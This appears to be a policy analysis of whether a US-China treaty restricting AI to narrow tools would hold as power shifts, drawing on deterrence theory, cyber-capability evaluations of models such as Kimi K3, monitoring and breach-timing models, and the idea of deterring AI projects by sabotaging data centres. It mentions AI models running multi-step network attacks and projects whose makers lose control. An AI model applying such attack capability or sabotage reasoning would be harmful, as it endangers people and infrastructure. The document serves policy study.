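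Chinese companies can use more chips than China produces, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American ones. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that closing those routes could lengthen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months. Both sources were arguing for tighter controls, and Anthropic, an American AI company, has a commercial interest in the outcome, so these figures are best read as estimates of what a determined policy could achieve. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from early December, considers both a more transactional American policy and stricter enforcement, and predicts something in between.

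A tool-only treaty would change the value of these advantages. A cap on training would stop the side with more chips from using them to build ever larger general models, although Finke points out that better data and algorithms would still improve models under a cap. Many narrow tools need far less computation than a frontier general model, so a state with a twentieth of the chips could still build good ones. But spare chips can run design searches, simulations, or many copies of a permitted system. These estimates suggest that the United States would gain in tools that need a lot of computation, but they aren't enough to determine which way power would shift across all tools together.

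If the lagging state is catching up, the leader is the declining side, and the same test applies with the roles reversed. For a leader that could expect 0.6 from acting now, with a loss of 0.05 to each side and δ at 0.95 as before, the treaty fails if the leader expects that share to drop below about 0.48 within a year. A government that believes its lead is about to vanish may have more reason to leave than the state behind it, so anyone judging a treaty should apply the test to both sides.

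### Cyber attack and defence

Cyber tools are the quickest to field. Anthropic argues that a state could put a new ability to find software flaws into use in "weeks, not years", which seems right for software that runs on existing computers. But a narrow tool may not be enough. Finding a flaw is a narrow task, while exploiting a whole network takes a long series of decisions, and the systems with the best results are general models acting as agents. A treaty based on Aguirre's definition might permit a tool that finds flaws but ban an agent that exploits them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let states keep running the agents they had when they signed.

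The best evidence on how fast a rival can copy AI capabilities comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. The strongest models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, whereas Kimi K3 never did. In another test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 averaged step 17, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and was built with a path through it, so the result suggests a threat to small, weakly protected organisations more than to a military command system.

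Models that anyone can download have recently trailed the best closed models by less than a year in cyber ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models, both Chinese, with the best closed ones. In mid-2026 they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether such models will soon match the large jumps that the best American models made in April. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek's got less far.

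The same tools also improve defence. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with early access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Each fix also protects Firefox users in rival countries. A lead in finding flaws is therefore most useful against software that only the rival uses and that the rival cannot inspect equally well.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon considers how such tools would affect a war. If both sides have similar tools, neither can be sure that its own systems will work, which might discourage both from attacking. If one side could find every intrusion in its own networks and disable the other's communications, it would have a large advantage in conventional fighting, at least for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether that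 is realistic.

In the estimate, f is close to 1 for cyber tools, but k rises within months. A state that keeps a six-month lead therefore gains a series of brief advantages. These lower the lagging state's share, but the share doesn't fall further every year unless the lead keeps growing.

### Weapons design and industrial production

Narrow tools suit many design problems. Fearon expects AI to keep making large advances on well-defined problems such as protein folding, and notes that a solution can lead almost immediately to a new drug or vaccine. Anthropic expects advanced general models to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, turning a lead in AI into a widening lead in other military technologies. Separate narrow tools for each field could provide part of that gain, but human teams would still have to connect the tools.

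A weapon design has no effect until someone builds it, and fielding a much better drone swarm takes factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions by organisations that disagree about costs and priorities. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, assumes that broadly capable AI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and militaries. Anthropic's estimate of weeks covers autonomous targeting and swarm coordination as well as hacking. The two can be reconciled because new software can reach existing drones quite quickly, while a new kind of drone has to go through design, production and training.

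This delay gives the rival time to copy. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American laboratories do the pioneering work and then using the results more effectively. Anthropic also concedes that faster adoption could outweigh weaker models. The Chinese military has already bought commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate groups of uncrewed vehicles.

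Fearon suggests that AI's most important military effect may be to favour whichever country uses it to make its defence industry radically more efficient. Success would probably depend more on government and society than on AI. For industrial production, f in the formula is small each year, but the effect accumulates, and the rival can't cancel it with a software update. Industrial production is also the channel through which the state with weaker models might gain power, since China has the larger manufacturing sector.

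### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A lagging state with nuclear weapons can deter a rival with superior drones and factories as long as it can still retaliate. Fearon argues that AI could end mutual vulnerability only by enabling a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, and that neither is likely. His definition of AI ranges from current machine learning to superintelligence, so his argument also covers permitted tools.

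A narrow AI tool can help find a submarine by picking its engine's sound out of ocean noise. But to carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to locate several submarines at once, along with missiles on trucks, bombers that may be in the air, and hidden weapons that crews could load onto any of them. It would then have to destroy them all before any could fire. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as intended on the first attempt. Automating more of the work would reduce human error but add hardware and software that could fail.

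An attacker also can't test a strike against a real enemy's whole arsenal, whereas an air-traffic system becomes reliable through years of use. Simulations rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody can check, and a more intelligent computer doesn't supply the missing data. Fearon therefore doubts that AI could even give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the chance of success.

The defender can then make an attack harder by adding decoys, moving launchers at random, and separating its nuclear communications more strictly from outside networks. If the oceans became transparent, it could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. A cyber attack would probably disrupt command systems only temporarily, so an attacker would have to follow it with physical destruction or the overthrow of the government.

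Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) supports Fearon with a stronger claim, that combining data from many sensors to find all of an enemy's weapons may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers. Decoys and other deception would make the task arbitrarily harder. This would limit what better software can do, but a problem that is intractable in general can still have easy instances, and finding a few submarines in predictable waters might be one. Fearon's conclusion applies only to states that have arranged their nuclear forces well.

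Copying works differently here than in most other channels, because acquiring the same submarine detector doesn't make the lagging state's own submarines any safer. It only lets that state find the leader's submarines, which could give both sides a reason to strike first. The lagging state needs a countermeasure to protect itself, and that takes hardware and time. New software on existing sensors could arrive before new submarines or launchers do. Fearon grants that a partial improvement in first-strike ability would probably set off an expensive arms race and could increase fear in a crisis, but he doubts that it would tempt many leaders into a planned attack.

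### Missile defence

A narrow tool could help a missile-defence system tell warheads from decoys and choose which interceptor to fire. The system would still need radars and interceptors, which take years to build, and the attacker has cheaper ways to respond. Fearon considers perfect defence even harder to achieve than a disarming strike.

Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit can change course unpredictably. If a missile picks its path at random, no amount of intelligence can predict it, and each extra missile or decoy makes tracking harder. An attacker worried about interference with guidance signals can program its missiles before launch and send them no signals afterwards, though this creates other dangers. A state could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small devices into its rival's territory or releasing underwater drones near ports.

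Some of this has already happened without advanced AI. Russian concern about American missile defences, and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, appears to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences cannot stop. The example suggests that a lagging state would try to restore its deterrent before it concluded that it had to go to war. But if it did so with hidden or pre-positioned weapons, they would be harder to control than missiles in silos.

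### From wrestling matches to auctions

Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the larger and more skilful side usually wins. He says conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, because the side losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much each side cares about the dispute and how much risk it will accept.

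North Korea shows how far nuclear weapons can shift power. Its population is 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is minuscule by comparison. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today the United States can't safely invade it and, despite its superiority, has no noticeable ability to make it give up its nuclear programme.

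This affects both p′ and c in the breakdown condition. Better tools can change who would win a conventional battle, but they reduce a nuclear state's share much less on the questions it cares about most. War would also remain ruinous for both sides. Fearon's argument is thus a strong reason to doubt that permitted tools would push China or the United States into a preventive war to secure its survival. It is a weaker reason to doubt that either would leave the treaty peacefully, because leaving would do far less damage than war.

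### The dispute over a decisive strategic advantage

Some writers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks, have argued that a large enough lead in AI could overturn nuclear deterrence. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes how such a lead might arise. A state that builds slightly better AI first could use it to speed up its own research, so that a small lead compounds into a large one.

The sceptics cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* mostly doubt that AI would let the leader overcome nuclear deterrence. To impose its will, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could bear, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. If a defence stops 99 of 100 warheads, the remaining one may still destroy a city. *Demonstrating Restraint* itself treats a decisive advantage as uncertain and notes that, even if one occurred, rivals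 might expect it to be temporary.

Fearon's argument is open to three objections. He assumes that a defender will notice the danger and have time to respond, but a very rapid advance could shorten that time from decades to months. He also sets aside highly effective mind control, which would make nuclear weapons a minor concern. Finally, the impossibility of testing a strike protects the defender only if the attacker insists on being confident of success, and a leader who already expected war might accept the gamble.

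These objections are much stronger against unrestricted AI than against permitted tools. The compounding advantage depends on AI that improves AI research across many fields, which a tool-only treaty would try to prevent. Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts expect from artificial general intelligence: irresistible military and cyber offence, protection from attack, explosive economic growth, and the ability to reprogram other countries' politics. Narrow tools could contribute to each, but it is hard to imagine specialised systems that people have to design and operate separately providing several together, faster than a rival could respond. Permitted tools therefore seem unlikely to give any country a decisive advantage as long as the treaty keeps AI limited to narrow tools, though a government might still act on a mistaken fear that they will.

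### Contests that nuclear weapons do not settle

Governments bargain over many things for which no one would risk a nuclear war, sometimes including territory. Fearon accepts that early users of AI on the battlefield might seize or hold marginal territory, just as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance.

Taiwan is the most important case between the United States and China. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region, which Fearon notes are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, at the start of an attack. But AI might help the defence more. An invading force has to cross open water, where improved surveillance can find it. American and allied forces could also disperse onto submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, if they had enough time to build them.

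The side that expects its position over Taiwan to weaken could therefore differ from the side that is behind in AI. If American tools make an invasion harder every year, China has more reason to act early. If China's missiles and targeting improve faster than American forces can disperse, the United States is the declining side. The result also depends on how much each side values Taiwan, because a China that valued it more could outbid a better-armed United States in Fearon's auction.

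Economic coercion is harder still to deter with nuclear weapons. Suppose the leader's tools give it the best medicines, chip designs and factory software, and it threatens to withhold them in a dispute over technical standards. The lagging state can't credibly threaten nuclear war over that. Fearon claims that a nuclear state can resist coercion on sufficiently important matters, but much of what a treaty would divide may not be important enough. The lagging state could build its own versions or buy from a third country, which would limit the leader's leverage but may take years.

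States without nuclear weapons have less protection. Unless an ally's guarantee remains convincing, their share in a dispute can fall as the conventional balance shifts against them, as any state's could before 1945. A tool-only treaty with many members could look stable between Washington and Beijing but still push a smaller signatory to seek nuclear weapons.

### A worked estimate

Suppose two roughly equal powers start with p = 0.5, a cost of 0.05 to each side and δ = 0.95. The inputs below are illustrative guesses.

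| Channel | Calculation | Fall in the lagging state's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and targeting | 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 3 points, once |
| Industrial production | 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.1 × 0.75 | 1.5 points a year |
| Exposure of nuclear forces | 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 40 points | 0.4 points a year |

The lagging state's share falls by 4.9 points in the first year and by 1.9 in each later year. The agreement passes the main test on every horizon. It would still pass if the cyber and targeting effect were three times as large, because that loss happens only once, but it would fail on horizons of roughly four to ten years if the industrial effect were three times as large. The slow industrial effect therefore matters more here than the cyber and targeting effect, which is the most likely to cause alarm.

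These results assume that the lagging state keeps some of the surplus from peace. If the leader can dictate new terms every year, a fall of about three points is enough to break the agreement, so even the original first-year fall of 4.9 points would break it.

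## Finding when a lagging state gains most from leaving or striking

The breakdown condition shows whether a lagging state has reason to act, but not when. A government that expects to lose ground for ten years could leave the treaty in any of those years. The best year to leave is often early, before the leader's advantage is large enough to alarm an outside observer.

### Windows of opportunity and vulnerability

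Political scientists use "window" to mean a period when a state's relative strength is falling or about to fall. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera (1999) distinguishes windows of opportunity, in which a state is losing the chance to attack successfully, from windows of vulnerability, in which the state itself is becoming easier to attack. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both.

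Windows can last for years or for weeks. In 1914 German leaders believed they had about three years before Russia completed a military build-up. They also expected a few weeks' advantage once mobilisation began, because their army could mobilise a month faster than Russia's. With AI tools, steady gains in factory software might open a window lasting a decade, while a sensor network that would expose the lagging state's submarines might leave only the months before the leader switched the network on. Diplomacy can also open a window, for example if an election in a chip-making country might end its supplies to the lagging state.

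*Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy 1987) argues that how strongly a window tempts a government depends on how fast it expects its military power to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and how likely it thinks it is to win now with acceptable losses. Leaders' attitudes to risk, their political security at home and the army's influence over policy also matter. Levy infers that weak states rarely start preventive wars, because they would probably lose. That is reassuring about a strike by a lagging state, but much less so about its leaving the treaty, which doesn't require winning a battle.

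The breakdown condition does not include the likelihood of a later war. A government that expects war anyway will value the treaty less, because it expects to enjoy the benefits only briefly.

Windows also damage diplomacy in ways an observer might notice. Van Evera argues that declining states hurry negotiations, distrust any promise they won't be able to enforce later, and sometimes provoke a crisis to test a rival's intentions, reasoning that a rival who fights now would have fought later anyway. Rising states tend to hide their grievances to avoid provoking an early attack. A lagging state that suddenly demands new terms by a fixed date may therefore be more worrying than one that has complained for years.

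### Comparing the possible dates

To locate the most dangerous date, compare what the lagging state would get by leaving in each year. Let p_t be the average share it could expect after leaving in year t and b_t what the treaty gives it that year, with c and δ as before. Leaving in year t is better than leaving a year later when

δ(p_t − p_{t+1}) > (1 − δ)(b_t − p_t + c)

The left side is what the state loses in all later years by delaying one year. The right side is the extra benefit it gets from staying in the treaty for that year. With δ = 0.95, a fall of one percentage point in the share outweighs a one-year benefit of up to 19 points over leaving, so waiting another year is rarely worthwhile once the decline has begun.

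A full comparison has to include every later exit date and the option of never leaving. Suppose the share the lagging state would get by leaving holds steady for a year and then falls by half. Leaving lowers each side's payoff by 0.02, and each year the treaty gives the lagging state the share it could have expected by leaving. The table shows each choice as a constant yearly income of equal value.

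| Year of exit | Share expected from leaving then | Value of the choice today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.40 | 0.380 |
| Year 1 | 0.40 | 0.381 |
| Year 2 | 0.38 | 0.364 |
| Year 3 | 0.30 | 0.296 |
| Year 4 | 0.20 | 0.216 |
| Never | 0.20 from year 4 on | 0.232 |

The lagging state does best by leaving in year 1, just before its share starts to fall. By year 4 the leader's advantage is at its largest, but the lagging state no longer gains from leaving, because that would bring 0.18 a year and staying brings 0.20. An observer who waits for a large lead will therefore look for trouble too late.

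The best date also depends on how much the lagging state would lose by leaving at different times. A state that is building its own chip plants might lose 0.10 a year to sanctions if it left now, 0.08 if it left in year 1 and 0.02 if it left in year 2 or later. The best date would then move to year 2, and the completion of the plants would be as important to watch as anything the leader does.

The leader can do this calculation too. If it expects the lagging state to leave or attack in year 1, it may prepare sanctions or hide its most valuable facilities. Van Evera warns that the leader may also strike first if it sees an advantage in doing so. A window that one side sees can therefore create a new first-strike problem between the two states.

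### Secret breach, withdrawal, sabotage and strikes

Instead of leaving openly, the lagging state can breach the treaty in secret, for example by training a banned general model on undeclared chips. It usually loses less this way than through its other options, because it keeps the treaty's benefits and loses almost nothing unless someone finds out. A secret breach is more attractive if inspections are weak, if a small and easily hidden cluster is enough, or if the other side would respond slowly. The first sign would probably be a discrepancy, such as chips that left a factory but appear in no inventory, or a data centre that uses more electricity than its declared work requires.

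Giving notice of withdrawal has greater drawbacks, because trading partners can react at once and the leader can resume work on general AI. It suits a state that has stockpiled chips, can make more, and expects other countries to sympathise. Much of the preparation would be visible. The state might build up reserves against sanctions, keep its general-AI teams together on permitted work, and complain publicly that the treaty benefits only one side.

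A lagging state can use sabotage to attack the source of the leader's advantage. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues lists possible targets, including chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. Sabotage is most attractive when it takes few resources and is deniable, and when the leader depends on a few facilities. The victim may see only a training run that goes badly or chips that fail unusually often, and both can happen without sabotage. Levy suggests that a state may also not need to be as sure that a major war is coming before it launches a limited attack.

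A missile strike on data centres or chip plants would do the most to slow the leader. Chip plants take longer to replace than data centres, so destroying them would slow the leader for longer, but many of the most important ones are in Taiwan and supply much of the world. A strike would also risk a war between nuclear powers, so it makes sense only for a government that expects something close to subjugation and thinks less drastic options have failed. Troop movements and missile preparations would probably give some warning. Mueller considers it safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously.

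A government need not take these options in order, and it may switch from one to another if its activities are discovered. For example, a state caught training a banned model may announce its withdrawal rather than destroy the model.

### How growing computing power shortens the time to respond

A secret breach is most tempting when the other side has little time to respond to it. Gan calculates how long the other side would have to respond under a 36-month pause in which two countries stop improving their frontier models but keep acquiring chips. In the main example, the lagging country is six months behind.

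Each country's research speed depends on the quality of its models, which help with research, and on the square root of the computing power it devotes to the work. Computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every year. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first, it supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

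If the leader stops, diffusion shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower covers the last stretch mostly through its own slower research. This is why it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. In a simpler version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u times the original lead, where u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. When u is 3.9, catching up takes about twice the original lead.

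When both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that began cheating after 12 months would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after 24 months would need only 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a breach and whether both countries would pay for it. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 in an open race. It gets 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other cheats. A cheater caught in time ends up in the open race. If monitoring would produce m findings a month on average and the other side has w months to respond, cheating doesn't pay when

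mw ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m cannot exceed about 0.056. Together, the two limits require a response time of at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breach would cost more than either country gains by avoiding a race, so the agreement can no longer hold. These dates change considerably with the assumptions.

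| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
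| Diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's progress, not 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| The countries are equal in models and computing power, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

(With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement lasts until so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.)

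Countries with more equal computing power need more monitoring. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, because its own research doesn't slow as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. A constant gap between models is therefore a poor measure of whether a treaty is safe from cheating, since the time available to respond can shrink while the gap stays the same.

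Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent of computing power. Under the square-root rule, that share would give China about 22 per cent of the leader's research capacity, compared with 13 per cent for the follower in the main example. In Gan's results, the last workable date for a follower with 27 per cent is month 8. On these assumptions, an agreement with China would become unworkable roughly between month 8 and month 19, and sooner if China could also use rented or smuggled chips.

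These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although in the main example a follower that cheats from the first day and overtakes the paused leader still reaches the final level of capability second. The payoffs reflect less danger than the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe used in the rest of the model. At 75 per cent, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race, so its threat to respond isn't credible and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At 25 per cent, the states gain less from cooperating and the agreement fails almost immediately.

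A tool-only treaty would probably create similar time pressure, because permitted tools give both countries a reason to keep buying chips that could later train a banned model. Losing ground in tools gives the lagging state a reason to leave early, but it also has a reason to wait, because a growing stock of chips makes a secret breach more promising over time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If the lagging state could always disable a dangerous project later, it would have less reason to act early. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that the major powers are already in roughly this position. They expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would feel threatened whether the project succeeded or its makers lost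 control of it, so they would act before either could happen.

Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage and moves through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, because hackers or bribed insiders could corrupt a training run more quietly. Building a data centre underground to protect it might take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could still reach the site during construction.

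Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to arise without a treaty, but they think states would have to maintain it. They recommend that governments make clear in advance which actions they would respond to and how, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a destabilising project from an ordinary service. They also argue that states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

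Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. A state might also reach superintelligence before its rival decided to act. Mazarr adds that nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, whereas under this scheme each side constantly threatens to attack first. This could leave both governments on a hair trigger, searching ambiguous evidence for a reason to strike.

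The objection about hundreds of targets is stronger against missiles than against hacking, and weaker if the dangerous project occupies only a few very large data centres. A treaty that required states to declare where their chips are would also give each side a list of targets. The objection about ambiguous evidence is harder to answer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence by sabotage requires red lines that rivals can monitor and are able and willing to enforce. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from getting the AI, but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and disrupt it. It may be impossible to keep security within that range for long.

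*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, because deterrence would slow both sides. But it warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If frontier projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A lagging state that expects this has a limited time for sabotage, as well as for leaving the treaty. It may attack while covert sabotage still works, even if the project it fears is years from completion. The leader's permitted cyber tools could shorten that time by making its networks harder to penetrate.

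### Why permitted tools offer no clear red line

The threat of sabotage is best suited to enforcing a tool-only treaty's bans. A large, prohibited training run is recognisable, and a state that disrupted one could say it was defending the agreement. A credible threat also makes leaving openly less attractive, because the departing state could expect attacks on its new general-AI programme.

Permitted tools are different because the leader's advantage comes from many lawful projects. In the earlier estimate, the lagging state lost 1.5 points a year because of better factory software. No single data centre produces that effect, so destroying one would hardly change it. The lagging state would have to keep attacking civilian research and industry, which would make it the violator. Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to spare ordinary AI services.

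A leader could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. If a rival threatened sabotage once the leader's targeting software passed a certain level of accuracy, the leader could stop just short of that level and improve its drones instead. This resembles the earlier territorial models, in which a series of small concessions never triggers a war.

A red line might still work for some individual tools. A network able to track every missile submarine at once and a greatly expanded missile defence would each be a distinct system with visible sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite that agreement as a model for preserving mutual vulnerability. But these red lines would apply to deployed hardware more than to the AI behind it, and they would not limit slower gains in industry or research.

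Mazarr expects even superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, and finds this reassuring because no single moment would give either side a reason to strike. That seems right about a sudden attack, but gradual change can still break a treaty. A long series of losses that each look harmless can give the lagging state a reason to leave, as the calculation with a loss of 5 points a year showed.

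### When leaders act on an advantage that isn't there

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual effects or rate of progress. A government that wrongly expects AI to make a rival invincible has the same motive to attack as one that is right. Van Evera reaches the same conclusion about windows of opportunity and vulnerability in general, and adds that false windows are much more common than real ones. Analysts should therefore calculate the dangerous date from the lagging state's own estimates, even if they seem mistaken, rather than from the actual gains used so far.

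This kind of error seems especially easy to make about tools, because developers advertise their systems, officials exaggerate threats to win budgets, and the most important military results are secret. The lagging state sees an impressive demonstration but not the months of work still needed to make the system reliable in the field. Mueller advises a leading state not to oversell the military potential of AI when its rival is insecure, but notes that the American government has less influence over how rivals see AI than companies seeking investment do.

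Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, give reasons to expect fewer false alarms. They think major powers will reach AI milestones too close together for anyone to exploit the gap, and that doubts about how long a lead will last discourage drastic action. Their argument applies better to single breakthroughs than to a lead that builds slowly across factories and armed forces. Mueller also points out that the leader might attack to preserve an advantage it had already gained, so false alarms can occur on either side.

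Even a frightened government will attack only if it decides that attacking is better than not attacking, and Mueller describes three ways to influence that decision. One is denial, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. The leading state can do this by hiding its facilities, hardening them, actively defending them or spreading the work across several sites. These measures cost money and slow development, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Denial also works poorly against attacks that carry almost no risk for the attacker, because a state may try them even with little chance of success.

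A leading state can try to deter attacks by threatening punishment, but damaging the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough, since a state that is losing the race might gladly accept equal damage on both sides. The leader must therefore threaten something worse, but such a threat is less believable when the attack is minor. Precise red lines make a threat more credible but also let an opponent see how far it can safely go. Punishment also requires knowing who was responsible, so it deters missile strikes much better than quiet sabotage. Mueller sees few drawbacks in getting better at tracing attacks, because this threatens only attackers.

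Reassurance makes peace more attractive. The leader might share technology, reveal more about its programmes or leave some of its own facilities vulnerable so that rivals could punish it for breaking its word. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. But a reputation changes slowly, and a suspicious rival will notice whatever confirms its fears. Reassurance is also the only one of the three that makes staying in the treaty more valuable. This matters because the lagging state can leave without attacking anyone, and stronger walls around the leader's data centres would not prevent that.

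The approaches can interfere with one another. A leader can't both protect its facilities completely and leave them exposed as a guarantee of good behaviour, and technology it shares to calm a rival may improve that rival's ability to attack. The conflict gets worse if the leader starts moving its chips underground shortly before its tools are due to improve, because the lagging state may conclude that it is about to lose its last chance for effective sabotage.

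## Ruling out other reasons an AI treaty might fail

A lagging state may leave a tool-only treaty for reasons other than its own decline. It may have had more to gain from cheating than from complying, inspections may have left it unsure whether the leader was complying, or a new government may have disliked the terms. These problems need different remedies. More inspectors, for example, would do little to keep a state in the treaty if it already believes the leader is obeying every rule.

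Analysts can tell the causes apart by imagining one fact changed at a time and asking whether the treaty would then hold. If the treaty would fail even if the balance of power stayed where it is today, something other than shifting power is enough to break it. If it would fail when power shifts but each government can see everything the other does, better inspections can't save it. The parties' behaviour can support or undermine the diagnosis, though several causes may be at work together.

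| Cause of failure | Typical sign | What would save the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to cheat | Both sides prepare secret programmes, whichever is gaining | Faster detection or heavier penalties |
| Weak inspections | Governments argue over whether anyone is complying | More access or better monitoring |
| Fear of inspections | A state that is complying still keeps inspectors out | Monitoring that reveals less |
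| Holding out for better terms | Both sides stall, although each would accept several possible deals | Agreement about whom time favours |
| Domestic politics | Positions change with leaders, not capabilities | A different government or coalition |
| Shifting power | The lagging state objects to lawful growth and wants guarantees for later years | A stable balance, or a promise the leader can't break |

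Uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). A treaty signed or abandoned just after a change of leader is therefore weak evidence about AI capabilities.

### The temptation to cheat

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two identical countries that are each trying to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. A country can develop at a baseline pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to succeed gets a benefit, A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.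 If either accelerates, both suffer c, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). When this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by accelerating, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. When c is larger than the gain, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

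Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so that accelerating alone adds 16 before c is subtracted. Mutual restraint gives each country 60. If c is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 66, so both accelerate and each ends up with 50. If c is 20, accelerating alone gives a country 56, so neither has reason to accelerate first. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate would still do better to accelerate and get 40 than to hold back and get 24.

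*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly 2026, in the online journal Just Security) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model, that is true only if the danger is large enough and each country expects the other to hold back. Martin and Kelly's sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), addresses the second condition, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also says restraint depends on confidence that the other side is constrained, and aims for inspections good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

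The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic. It argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. The RAND arithmetic supports this once a rival is already accelerating, because a country then incurs c whatever it does. It doesn't show that a country would start a race if it expected its rival not to. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, similarly argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests under some conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today.

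Countries that decide repeatedly can sustain restraint even where a single decision would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose c is still 10, the technology has a one-in-ten chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn the same at either pace until it does. Both hold back until one accelerates, after which they race permanently. A country that cheats gains a head start for one round, worth a tenth of 16, or 1.6, but sets off a race that leaves it 10 worse off. Restraint therefore holds, provided each country quickly sees what the other has done.

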